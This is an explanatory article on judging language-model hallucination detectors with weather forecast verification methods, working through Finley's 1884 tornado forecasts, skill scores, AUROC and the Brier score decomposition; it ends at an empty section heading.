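# Judging hallucination detectors by the methods of weather forecast verification

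## What hallucination detectors do, and what it means to verify a forecast

A hallucination is an output of an AI system, or part of one, that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write hallucinations in the same fluent prose as everything else, so readers cannot identify them by style. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination. Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what actually happened to find out how good the forecasts are and where they go wrong. Meteorologists have studied it since at least 1884, according to *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026). Their methods also apply to hallucination detectors because a detector, like a forecaster, assigns a number to a yes-or-no event, and someone later checks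 the outcome.

The word "hallucination" covers many kinds of failure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on confabulation, in which an answer is both wrong and arbitrary. When asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model would sometimes correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly name KRAS G12D, although the instructions were identical. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data fails differently, repeating the same wrong answer every time. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, use five types of hallucination, including claims that contradict known facts, claims that conflict with a supplied document, and answers that violate an instruction. They treat each type as a separate yes-or-no question,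 so an answer that counts as clean for one type may still contain an error of another. Weather forecasters also have to define the event they are predicting, and can verify a forecast of "rain" only once someone has specified an amount, a place and a period.

### How detectors produce a score

Sampling methods put the same question to the model several times and score the answer by how much the replies disagree. Because two replies can differ in wording and still agree, semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, compares their meanings. It samples about ten answers, groups those that imply each other (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy across the groups. The entropy is low when one meaning dominates and high when many meanings share the probability. According to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language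 models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering the question.

Token-probability methods need only one answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, and the detector turns low probabilities into a high hallucination score. Some versions average over the whole answer. Another, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, takes the lowest probability among the tokens that carry the key concepts, on the reasoning that one low-probability name or date matters more than many high-probability filler words.

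A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's output is true from the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its next token. It is trained on examples of true and false output. Probes take little compute to run. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares them with sampling, which requires five or more extra generations for every prompt, and reports that a linear boundary separates truthful from hallucinated states in the middle-to-late layers of three open models. Researchers have also trained probes to judge single claims and single named entities within a longer answer, according to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026). Their weakness is that they depend on their training data. When Farquhar and colleagues tested a probe on questions from a dataset it hadn't been trained on, its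 performance dropped.

Source-checking methods compare the output with a document or database and score it by how poorly the evidence supports it. Many use a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. *HalluScan* (2026) finds that these models tend to rate fluent text favorably even when it is factually wrong.

A judge is another model that reads the output and returns a verdict. Liu and colleagues compare two kinds. One is a general-purpose language model, gpt-6-sol, which they ask for a verdict and its own estimate of the probability. The others are "decision models", recent systems that return only a probability for each verdict in a fixed set. These cost between 0.5% and 10% as much per item as gpt-6-sol.

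These approaches miss different errors. *DECK* (2026) classifies hallucinations by whether the model repeats the error across samples and whether it gives the wrong words a high probability. When an error has both properties, sampling misses it because the samples agree, and token-probability methods miss it because the probabilities are high. A judge can in principle catch such an error if it has the right answer.

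### Scores as forecasts, labels as observations

To evaluate a detector, researchers need a label for each output that records whether it is a hallucination. The label can come from a person, a database or another model. Farquhar and colleagues labelled 150 claims from machine-written biographies by hand. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which gave the researchers too many outputs to label by hand. They instead gave the reference answers to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it mark each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. They then dropped the abstentions. Either way, the result is a list of pairs, each containing the detector's score for an output and a label of 1 (hallucination) or 0 (correct).

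Weather forecasters keep the same kind of list. If a forecaster states a 70% chance of rain and the gauge records rain, the pair goes into the archive as 0.7 and 1. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) is based on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast value occurs together with each outcome. Each measure defined below summarises only part of that distribution.

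A weather forecaster predicts rain that hasn't fallen yet, while a hallucination detector estimates whether text already written contains a hallucination. This difference doesn't matter for verification, because JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the World Meteorological Organization's joint working group on the subject, describes its methods as suitable for estimates as well as forecasts. A second difference is that rain gauges are usually more trustworthy than hallucination labels, and errors in the labels can distort every score computed from them.

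### When a score is not a probability

The analogy is imperfect because a rain forecast of 0.7 is a probability, while many detector scores are not. Ten sampled answers that all differ in meaning, weighted equally, have an entropy of about 2.3. Perplexity, a common summary of token probabilities, starts at 1 and has no upper limit. For measures of agreement between samples, a higher score suggests a lower risk of hallucination.

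A score between 0 and 1 may not be safe to read as a probability. *HalluScan* says users should be able to expect an 80% chance of hallucination when the score is 0.8, but only a check against labels can establish that. Liu and colleagues made such a check on the confidence that judges attach to their verdicts. One decision model, gpt-6-luna, gave at least 90% confidence to 65% of its decisions, but only 77% of those were right.

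The remedy is recalibration, which replaces each score with the frequency of hallucinations among outputs with that score, measured on labelled outputs that were not used to build the detector. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)), where s is the raw score, p is the resulting probability, and A and B are chosen to fit the labelled cases. Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It sorts the cases by score, merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises, and gives every case in a group the frequency of hallucinations in that group.

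In a small example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowers a raw confidence of 0.6 to 0.5 and one of 0.9 to 0.85. Confidence here means the probability that an answer is right, so the second answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, rather than the 10% implied by the raw score. The correction depends on the quality of the labelled data used to fit it, and the frequencies of right answers in that data may no longer hold if users later ask harder questions or questions on another subject.

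### Flags against labels

Often nobody uses the probability directly. A newsroom or a law firm wants to know which answers to check, so it sets a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. This turns the forecast into a plain yes or no, and meteorologists lay such forecasts out in a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector examines 1,000 answers of which 100 are hallucinations:

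| | Label: hallucination | Label: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (hits) | 90 (false alarms) | 170 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (misses) | 810 (correct negatives) | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, 100 of which are hallucinations, and flags 80 of the hallucinations and 90 of the correct answers. Its detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of hallucinations that it flags, or 80%. Its false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, or 10%. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, which is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

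Meteorologists usually quote the complement of precision, the false alarm ratio, which here is 90 out of 170, or 53%. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate because both have the 90 false alarms as their numerator. The false-positive rate divides them by the number of correct answers, which matters to someone whose correct work might be flagged, while the false alarm ratio divides them by the number of flags, which matters to the person who has to review them. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as having a 10% false-positive rate even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

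Meteorologists have confused these terms themselves, since they also call the false-positive rate the "false alarm rate". *False alarms and close calls*, a study of weather warnings in the United States, gives a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003 and explains that only one warning in four came true. The figure is therefore a false alarm ratio; a false-positive rate of 0.76 would mean that forecasters had issued warnings on three quarters of the occasions without a tornado. In 2009 the journal *Weather and Forecasting* printed a correction to earlier work, *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

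A single summary score can hide which kind of error a detector makes. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers left unflagged. On 2,675 responses that were supposed to stick to a supplied source, 943 of which were hallucinated, a decision model called pplx and the general-purpose gpt-6-sol both scored 82.7%. But pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the correct answers, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Those rates and counts give a precision of about 92% for pplx and 64% for gpt-6-sol. A reviewer would therefore have a very different workload with each model, despite the equal scores.

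### The ROC curve and AUROC

All of these rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it lets the detector catch more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", or "relative operating characteristic" among meteorologists) shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The table above gives one point on such a curve, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%. The curve for a detector that does no better than chance follows the diagonal, while the curve for a perfect detector goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

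AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counted as half. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct outputs, which counts as 3. The one at 0.4 scores higher than one and ties with another, which counts as 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

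Li and colleagues use AUROC as their primary measure, and Farquhar and colleagues use it as one of their two main measures. AUROC needs no threshold, and because it depends only on the order of the scores, researchers can use it to compare an entropy with a perplexity without turning either into a probability. But the result depends on the model and the questions as well as the detector. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across the 30 combinations of task and model that Farquhar and colleagues tested. It scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on the question-answering sets of Li and colleagues, who used other models, mostly other datasets and five samples per question. Deeper access to the model does not guarantee a better ranking either. On one small Llama model, two detectors that both read internal activations averaged 0.75 and 0.57.

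Farquhar and colleagues loosely describe AUROC as a measure that "captures both precision and recall". The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate and does not show precision.

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, which is also a drawback. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though a stated 80% becomes 40%. Glahn (2004), reviewing a verification textbook that relied heavily on the ROC curve, called it "a major deficiency" that a poorly calibrated forecast can look as good as a well-calibrated one.

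### What makes a forecast good

Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separates three meanings of "good". One is consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. A forecaster who privately believes in a 30% chance of rain but announces 60% to be on the safe side is being inconsistent, whatever the weather turns out to be. Verifiers try to discourage this with proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. A detector has no private judgement, so the nearest equivalent is that its reported number should be the best estimate available from its evidence, without being adjusted to suit a benchmark. A similar concern applies to AI weather forecasting, where developers now use verification scores in training. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns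 that the choice of score can then shape the forecasts, for instance by making them too smooth.

Value is the benefit to somebody who acts on the forecast. JWGFVR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value. Similarly, a detector adds little value by correctly clearing answers that nobody doubted. Conversely, missing fog at an airport can have such serious consequences that forecasters may be right to predict it more often than it occurs. A hospital checking drug doses might reasonably want a detector that flags too many answers in the same way, while a publisher with only two fact-checkers might not.

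Most of verification concerns quality, the match between forecasts and what happened. Two of its aspects matter most for detectors. Checking calibration, or reliability, means grouping answers by score and seeing whether, for example, about 80% of those that scored 0.8 were hallucinations. Checking discrimination means grouping answers by outcome and seeing whether the hallucinations scored higher than the correct answers. AUROC measures only discrimination, while the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, depends on both.

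A detector can be perfectly calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations. A detector that gives every answer a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the answers are hallucinations, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. A second detector gives each hallucination 0.51 and each correct answer 0.50. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, because every answer scored 0.51 is a hallucination and no answer scored 0.50 is. Recalibration would fix the second detector completely by mapping 0.51 to 1 and 0.50 to 0, but it can't improve the first, which gives every answer the same score.

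## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884: why percentage correct fails for rare events

In 1882 the US Army Signal Corps, which issued the country's weather forecasts at the time, put Sergeant John P. Finley in charge of investigating tornadoes and working out how to forecast them, as Geelhart recounts in *John P. Finley's Rules for Tornado Forecasting*. Two years later Finley ran an experiment. Twice a day from March to May 1884, he judged from the latest weather map whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none, and checked both against reports of funnel clouds. In July he published the results, which were generally more than 95% correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

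| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Someone who had forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 of them, or 98.2%.

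Finley made 95 errors (72 false alarms and 23 misses), while a constant forecast of no tornado would have produced 51, one for each tornado. Compared with the constant forecast, each hit removes an error and each false alarm adds one. A forecaster can therefore beat it on percentage correct only if hits outnumber false alarms, and Finley had 28 hits to 72 false alarms.

Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, replied first, within two months. He thought the experiment showed progress but saw a fallacy in the scoring. It gave a correct forecast of no tornado as much credit as a correct forecast of a tornado, although most districts have no tornado on most days. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could equal or beat Finley "without any study of the meteorological record" by always predicting no tornado (transcribed in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*).

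Gilbert added that never forecasting a tornado would have scored higher than Finley's forecasts in every period that Finley published. Murphy's monthly counts confirm this for March, April and May, except for Finley's eight-hour forecasts in May. Ten of those were for a tornado, and eight of the ten came true. The same counts work out to 98.6% correct for the eight-hour forecasts, against 97.5% for never forecasting a tornado.

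The same arithmetic applies to hallucination detectors. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of Finley's cases. If hallucinations are about as rare, at 2% of a model's outputs, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. Flagging nothing can also be more accurate than using a detector when hallucinations are more common. The invented detector that checked 1,000 answers, with 80 hits and 90 false alarms, is 89% accurate. A detector that flagged none of those answers would be 90% accurate but would miss all 100 hallucinations.

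### The scores of Gilbert, Peirce and Heidke

Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct negatives, so that forecasters could not raise their score by correctly predicting no tornado. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives Finley 28/123, or 0.23. Meteorologists have since reinvented the ratio at least twice and now call it the threat score or the critical success index.

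Gilbert was not satisfied with this ratio, because it tends to be higher for common events. It is 0.97 for Finley's forecasts of no tornado. He therefore worked out how many hits Finley could have expected by chance. With 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes spread at random over 2,803 occasions, the expected number is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8. Subtracting this from both the top and the bottom of the ratio for tornado forecasts gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.22.

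Some contemporaries objected to how Gilbert matched forecasts with tornadoes. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, applied the first ratio to Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got 15%, from 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses. He complained that a tornado five miles outside the district Finley had named counted against Finley twice, as a false alarm in one district and a miss in the next. Giving partial credit according to distance raised the figure to 49%. Hazen chose the weights after studying the forecasts, so the 49% doesn't mean much, but his complaint is fair and applies to every score computed from a table of such counts.

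The logician C. S. Peirce replied in November 1884 with a different score. Suppose an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts and a guesser makes the rest, saying "tornado" at random with probability *q*. The detection rate is then *i* + (1 − *i*)*q*, because the infallible forecaster catches every tornado and the guesser catches a share *q* of them. The false-positive rate is (1 − *i*)*q*, because only the guesser raises false alarms. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate leaves *i*, which is Peirce's score. For Finley it is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. His rates match those expected if an infallible forecaster made 52% of the forecasts and a guesser made the rest, saying "tornado" about one time in 18.

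Heidke's score, published in 1926, counts correct forecasts of both kinds and subtracts those expected by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct negatives, or 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all. He got 2,708 right, 52.4 more than chance. A perfect forecaster would have got 147.4 more than chance, so Finley's score is 52.4/147.4, or 0.36. Statisticians call this measure Cohen's kappa. Murphy discovered that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had already derived it in 1888, without claiming that it had any scientific value. Doolittle thought it pointless to average forecasts of tornadoes with forecasts of no tornado, and believed that correcting the average for chance only made the problem harder to see.

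Gilbert's chance-corrected score of 0.22 and Heidke's score of 0.36 differ only in scale. If *G* is Gilbert's score, Heidke's is 2*G*/(1 + *G*), so the two always rank forecasters the same way. Peirce's score can rank them differently because it divides the false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Each extra hit adds 1/51 to Finley's Peirce score and each extra false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so one hit offsets almost 54 false alarms. For rare events, Peirce's score is therefore close to the detection rate alone, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre.

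If Finley had issued another 100 tornado forecasts and 10 of them had come true, Peirce's score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.69, but Gilbert's first ratio would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.18 and Heidke's score from 0.36 to 0.28. Whether the extra forecasts would have been an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a tornado than to raise a false alarm.

### Skill and the reference forecast

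Meteorologists use "skill" to mean accuracy compared with that of a reference forecast, usually one that requires no expertise. CAWCR lists three common references: random chance, climatology (the long-term average) and persistence (the assumption that the weather will stay as it is). A skill score expresses the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

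Heidke's score applies this formula to the number of correct forecasts, with chance as the reference. The Brier skill score applies it to probability forecasts, usually with the base rate as the reference.

The choice of reference can change the sign of a skill score. Finley's 2,708 correct forecasts give a skill of 0.36 when the reference is random forecasts, but (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86, when the reference is never forecasting a tornado. CAWCR advises that chance is usually not the best reference, since climatology or persistence is often harder to beat.

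Despite the negative figure, Finley's forecasts had some value. In 1893 the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen examined what had followed each kind of forecast. A tornado occurred after 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and after 0.9% of his other forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one. But percentage correct treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so issuing a warning with a 28% chance of coming true lowers the expected score.

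### Equitability and hedging

The table below adds two forecasters, one who always forecasts no tornado and one who always forecasts a tornado.

| Measure | Finley | Never a tornado | Always a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Gilbert's first ratio | 0.23 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gilbert's ratio, corrected for chance | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
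| Heidke's score | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

A measure is equitable if it gives every unskilled forecaster the same expected score, whether the forecaster guesses at random or always makes the same forecast. Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain in *Equitability Revisited* that under a measure without this property, a forecaster with some real skill may score lower than someone who guesses in the way the measure favours, and would then do better to guess that way too. Percentage correct is far from equitable, and Gilbert's first ratio is slightly inequitable.

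Peirce's and Heidke's scores pass. Gilbert's chance-corrected ratio does not quite pass, although meteorologists often call it the "equitable threat score". Hogan and colleagues show that random forecasts have an expected score slightly above zero, which drops below 0.01 only when the sample has more than about 30 forecasts. With Finley's 2,803 forecasts, the difference is negligible.

Hedging means issuing a forecast that differs from one's real belief in order to get a better score. This definition is harder to apply to yes-or-no forecasts than to probabilities, because forecasters are rarely certain and almost any plain "yes" or "no" misstates their belief. A more useful question is how probable an event must be before forecasting it improves the expected score. For percentage correct, the threshold is 50%, so a forecaster who knew only that warnings like Finley's came true 28% of the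 time would do best to withdraw all of them. For Peirce's score, the threshold is the base rate, here 1.8%, because a warning with probability *q* of being correct adds an average of *q*/51 to the score and subtracts an average of (1 − *q*)/2,752. If an employer wants a warning whenever the chance of a tornado exceeds 20%, a forecaster could still improve the expected percentage correct by withholding a warning at 30%, or the expected Peirce score by issuing one at 5%.

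A proper scoring rule for probability forecasts removes the incentive to hedge but sacrifices equitability. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that the two properties conflict for a wide class of measures. For example, if a forecaster knows only that tornadoes occur 1.8% of the time, a proper score must reward stating 1.8% every time more than stating 50% every time. Neither forecast distinguishes dangerous days from quiet ones, so an equitable score would have to rate them equally.

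### When events become very rare

Even the scores that handle Finley's table well can fail as events become rarer. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) took 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland and raised the amount of rain that counted as an event. As this threshold rose, both the detection rate and the false-positive rate fell towards zero. Peirce's score is the difference between the two rates, so it must also fall towards zero, or "degenerate" as meteorologists say, however much better than chance the forecasts are.

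As events become rarer, the number of hits usually falls faster than the number of events. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might issue exactly as many forecasts as there are events and have a detection rate equal to the square root of the base rate. Issuing the same number of forecasts at random would give a detection rate equal to the base rate.

| Base rate | Detection rate | Detection rate by chance | Peirce's score | Extremal dependence index |
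|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

In the last row the forecaster catches 100 times as many events as the guesser, but Peirce's score has almost vanished. The last column shows one of the two measures that Ferro and Stephenson proposed to deal with this. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate, the extremal dependence index is

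EDI = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

The extremal dependence index is 0 for random forecasts, where *H* equals *F*, and its maximum is 1. Because it uses logarithms, it measures how quickly the detection rate falls relative to the false-positive rate. In the constructed example, *H* approaches the square root of *F*, so the index approaches one third. The second measure, the symmetric extremal dependence index, adds terms in log(1 − *H*) and log(1 − *F*), so swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" does not change the score.

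An older measure, the extreme dependency score of 2008, also avoided degenerating, but a forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting the event every time. It also changed with the base rate. In an artificial example from Ferro and Stephenson, the base rate rises from 10% to 30% while the detection rate stays at 55% and the false-positive rate at 5%. The older score drops from 0.59 to 0.34, but the new index stays at 0.67.

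Ferro and Stephenson recommend matching the number of forecasts to the number of events before computing their indices. They call this recalibration, although it only moves the threshold and does not turn scores into probabilities. Finley's forecasts can't be adjusted this way because they were yes or no, with no threshold to move. He forecast 100 tornadoes and 51 occurred in total, so his index of 0.72 reflects both his ability to tell dangerous days from quiet ones and his tendency to forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred.

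Measures of this kind also need a lot of data. Hogan and colleagues examined a similar measure, the symmetric extreme dependency score, for random forecasters who predict an event as often as it occurs and so should score zero. With a base rate of 2% and 1,000 forecasts, their expected score is about −0.5, because 20 randomly placed predictions of the event usually miss all 20 occurrences, which gives the minimum score. The expected score is within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000 forecasts.

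## One detector worked by hand: the Brier score, reliability and resolution

Finley could only forecast "tornado" or "no tornado", and percentage correct gave him a reason to withhold warnings that were worth issuing. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for forecasters who state a probability instead. He complained that forecasters had to either ignore the scoring system or let it determine their forecasts, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do either.

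The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For *N* outputs, where *pᵢ* is the probability of hallucination given to output *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 if that output is a hallucination and 0 if it is not,

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

A perfect detector scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Brier added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his scores are twice as large as today's. His example of ten forecasts scores 0.095 under the modern formula. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who stated 30% every time would have scored 0.21. One who stated 0% every time, like the forecaster who never predicts a tornado, would have scored 0.30. A forecaster with no skill therefore does best by stating the base rate.

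### Why the score is proper

Suppose the true chance of a hallucination is *q* and the stated probability is *p*. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*). The other part is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true chance, which makes the Brier score proper. It is also strictly proper, which *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines as a proper score for which no other forecast does as well as the true probability. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% but announces 60% expects a score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for announcing 30%.

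Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% and only 0.30 for stating 0%. If any probability above 50% is treated as a "yes", counting errors is proper but not strictly so, because 51% and 99% get the same score.

Brier expected forecasters to learn this from experience. He wrote that anyone who stated only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it was "fooling nobody but himself". When a Weather Bureau section tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts, he attributed some of the early criticism to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

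Researchers now use the score on language models for the same reason. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives models four-choice questions and scores the probability they assign to their answers. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which is *q*(1 − *q*) with *q* = 0.25.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log *p* if the output is a hallucination and −log(1 − *p*) if it is not. The two scores differ most on confident errors. The table gives the penalty, using natural logarithms, when a detector gave a low probability to an output that was a hallucination.

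| Stated probability of hallucination | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a single hallucination with a score of exactly 0 makes the detector's average logarithmic penalty infinite. This can easily happen with judges that write their probability as text, since they can write 0 or 1. But the Brier score barely distinguishes 0.01 from 0.001, and the difference might matter a great deal to someone who relies on the detector to rule out errors. The logarithmic score suits that user better, provided the detector never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

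### Splitting the score into three parts

A poor Brier score can mean that a detector's probabilities are wrong or that it can't tell hallucinations from correct answers. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the score so that these two problems can be measured separately. The derivation uses the same algebra as the propriety proof.

Put all outputs with the same score into one group. Group *k* holds a share *wₖ* of all outputs, its score is *pₖ*, and a fraction *fₖ* of its outputs are hallucinations. Within the group, the mean squared error is *fₖ*(1 − *pₖ*)² + (1 − *fₖ*)*pₖ*². This is the expression from the proof, with the observed frequency *fₖ* in place of the true chance, so it equals (*pₖ* − *fₖ*)² + *fₖ*(1 − *fₖ*). Averaging over the groups gives

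Brier = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *fₖ*)² + Σ *wₖ* *fₖ*(1 − *fₖ*)

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, credits this first step to Sanders in 1963 and the next one to Murphy. Let *b* be the base rate, which is the weighted average of the *fₖ*. It follows that Σ *wₖ*(*fₖ* − *b*)² = Σ *wₖ* *fₖ*² − *b*², and therefore that

Σ *wₖ* *fₖ*(1 − *fₖ*) = *b*(1 − *b*) − Σ *wₖ*(*fₖ* − *b*)²

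Substituting this into the first equation gives Murphy's result:

Brier = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *fₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*fₖ* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Lower is better, despite the term's name, and zero means perfect calibration.

Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the base rate. It is high when some groups consist almost entirely of hallucinations and others contain almost none. Resolution depends on how the detector sorts the outputs, not on the probabilities it assigns to the groups, since *pₖ* does not appear in its formula.

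Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every detector tested on the same outputs. It is 0.25 when half of the outputs are hallucinations, 0.16 when a fifth are, and 0.0196 when 2% are. Brier scores from test sets with different base rates therefore cannot be compared directly.

The Brier skill score makes some allowance for this by comparing the detector with one that always states the base rate, whose Brier score is the uncertainty term:

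skill = 1 − Brier / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A detector thus beats the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

### A constructed detector

An imaginary detector gives each of 1,000 answers one of three scores, and 200 of the answers are hallucinations. All its results below are calculated from these invented counts.

| Score | Answers | Hallucinations | Observed frequency |
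|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 42 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 78 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The three terms are:

reliability = 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.06)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.39)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.0045

resolution = 0.7 × (0.06 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.39 − 0.2)² + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.0569

uncertainty = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The Brier score is therefore 0.0045 − 0.0569 + 0.16 = 0.1076. Adding up the squared errors directly gives the same answer. The group at 0.1 contributes 42 × 0.81 + 658 × 0.01 = 40.6, the group at 0.5 contributes 200 × 0.25 = 50, and the group at 0.9 contributes 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 17. The total is 107.6, or 0.1076 per answer. The skill score is 1 − 0.1076/0.16, or 0.33.

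AUROC compares each of the 200 hallucinations with each of the 800 correct answers, which makes 160,000 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the hallucination has the higher score and as 0.5 if the two tie. Each of the 80 hallucinations at 0.9 outscores 780 correct answers and ties with 20, for a total of 790. Each of the 78 at 0.5 outscores 658 and ties with 122, for 719. Each of the 42 at 0.1 outscores none and ties with 658, for 329. The sum over all 200 hallucinations is 133,100, and dividing by 160,000 gives an AUROC of 0.832.

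Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more simply, as differences between the Brier scores of three forecasts. The detector as it stands scores 0.1076, the same detector after recalibration scores 0.1031, and a forecast that always states the base rate scores 0.16. Reliability is the first score minus the second, or how much recalibration would lower the Brier score. Resolution is the third minus the second, or how far the recalibrated detector beats the base rate.

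Siegert's method also works for other scores. The constructed detector's average logarithmic score is 0.359. Recalibration would lower it to 0.343, and always stating 0.2 would give 0.500. For this score, the reliability term is 0.016 and the resolution term is 0.158, so resolution is again much larger.

### The reliability diagram

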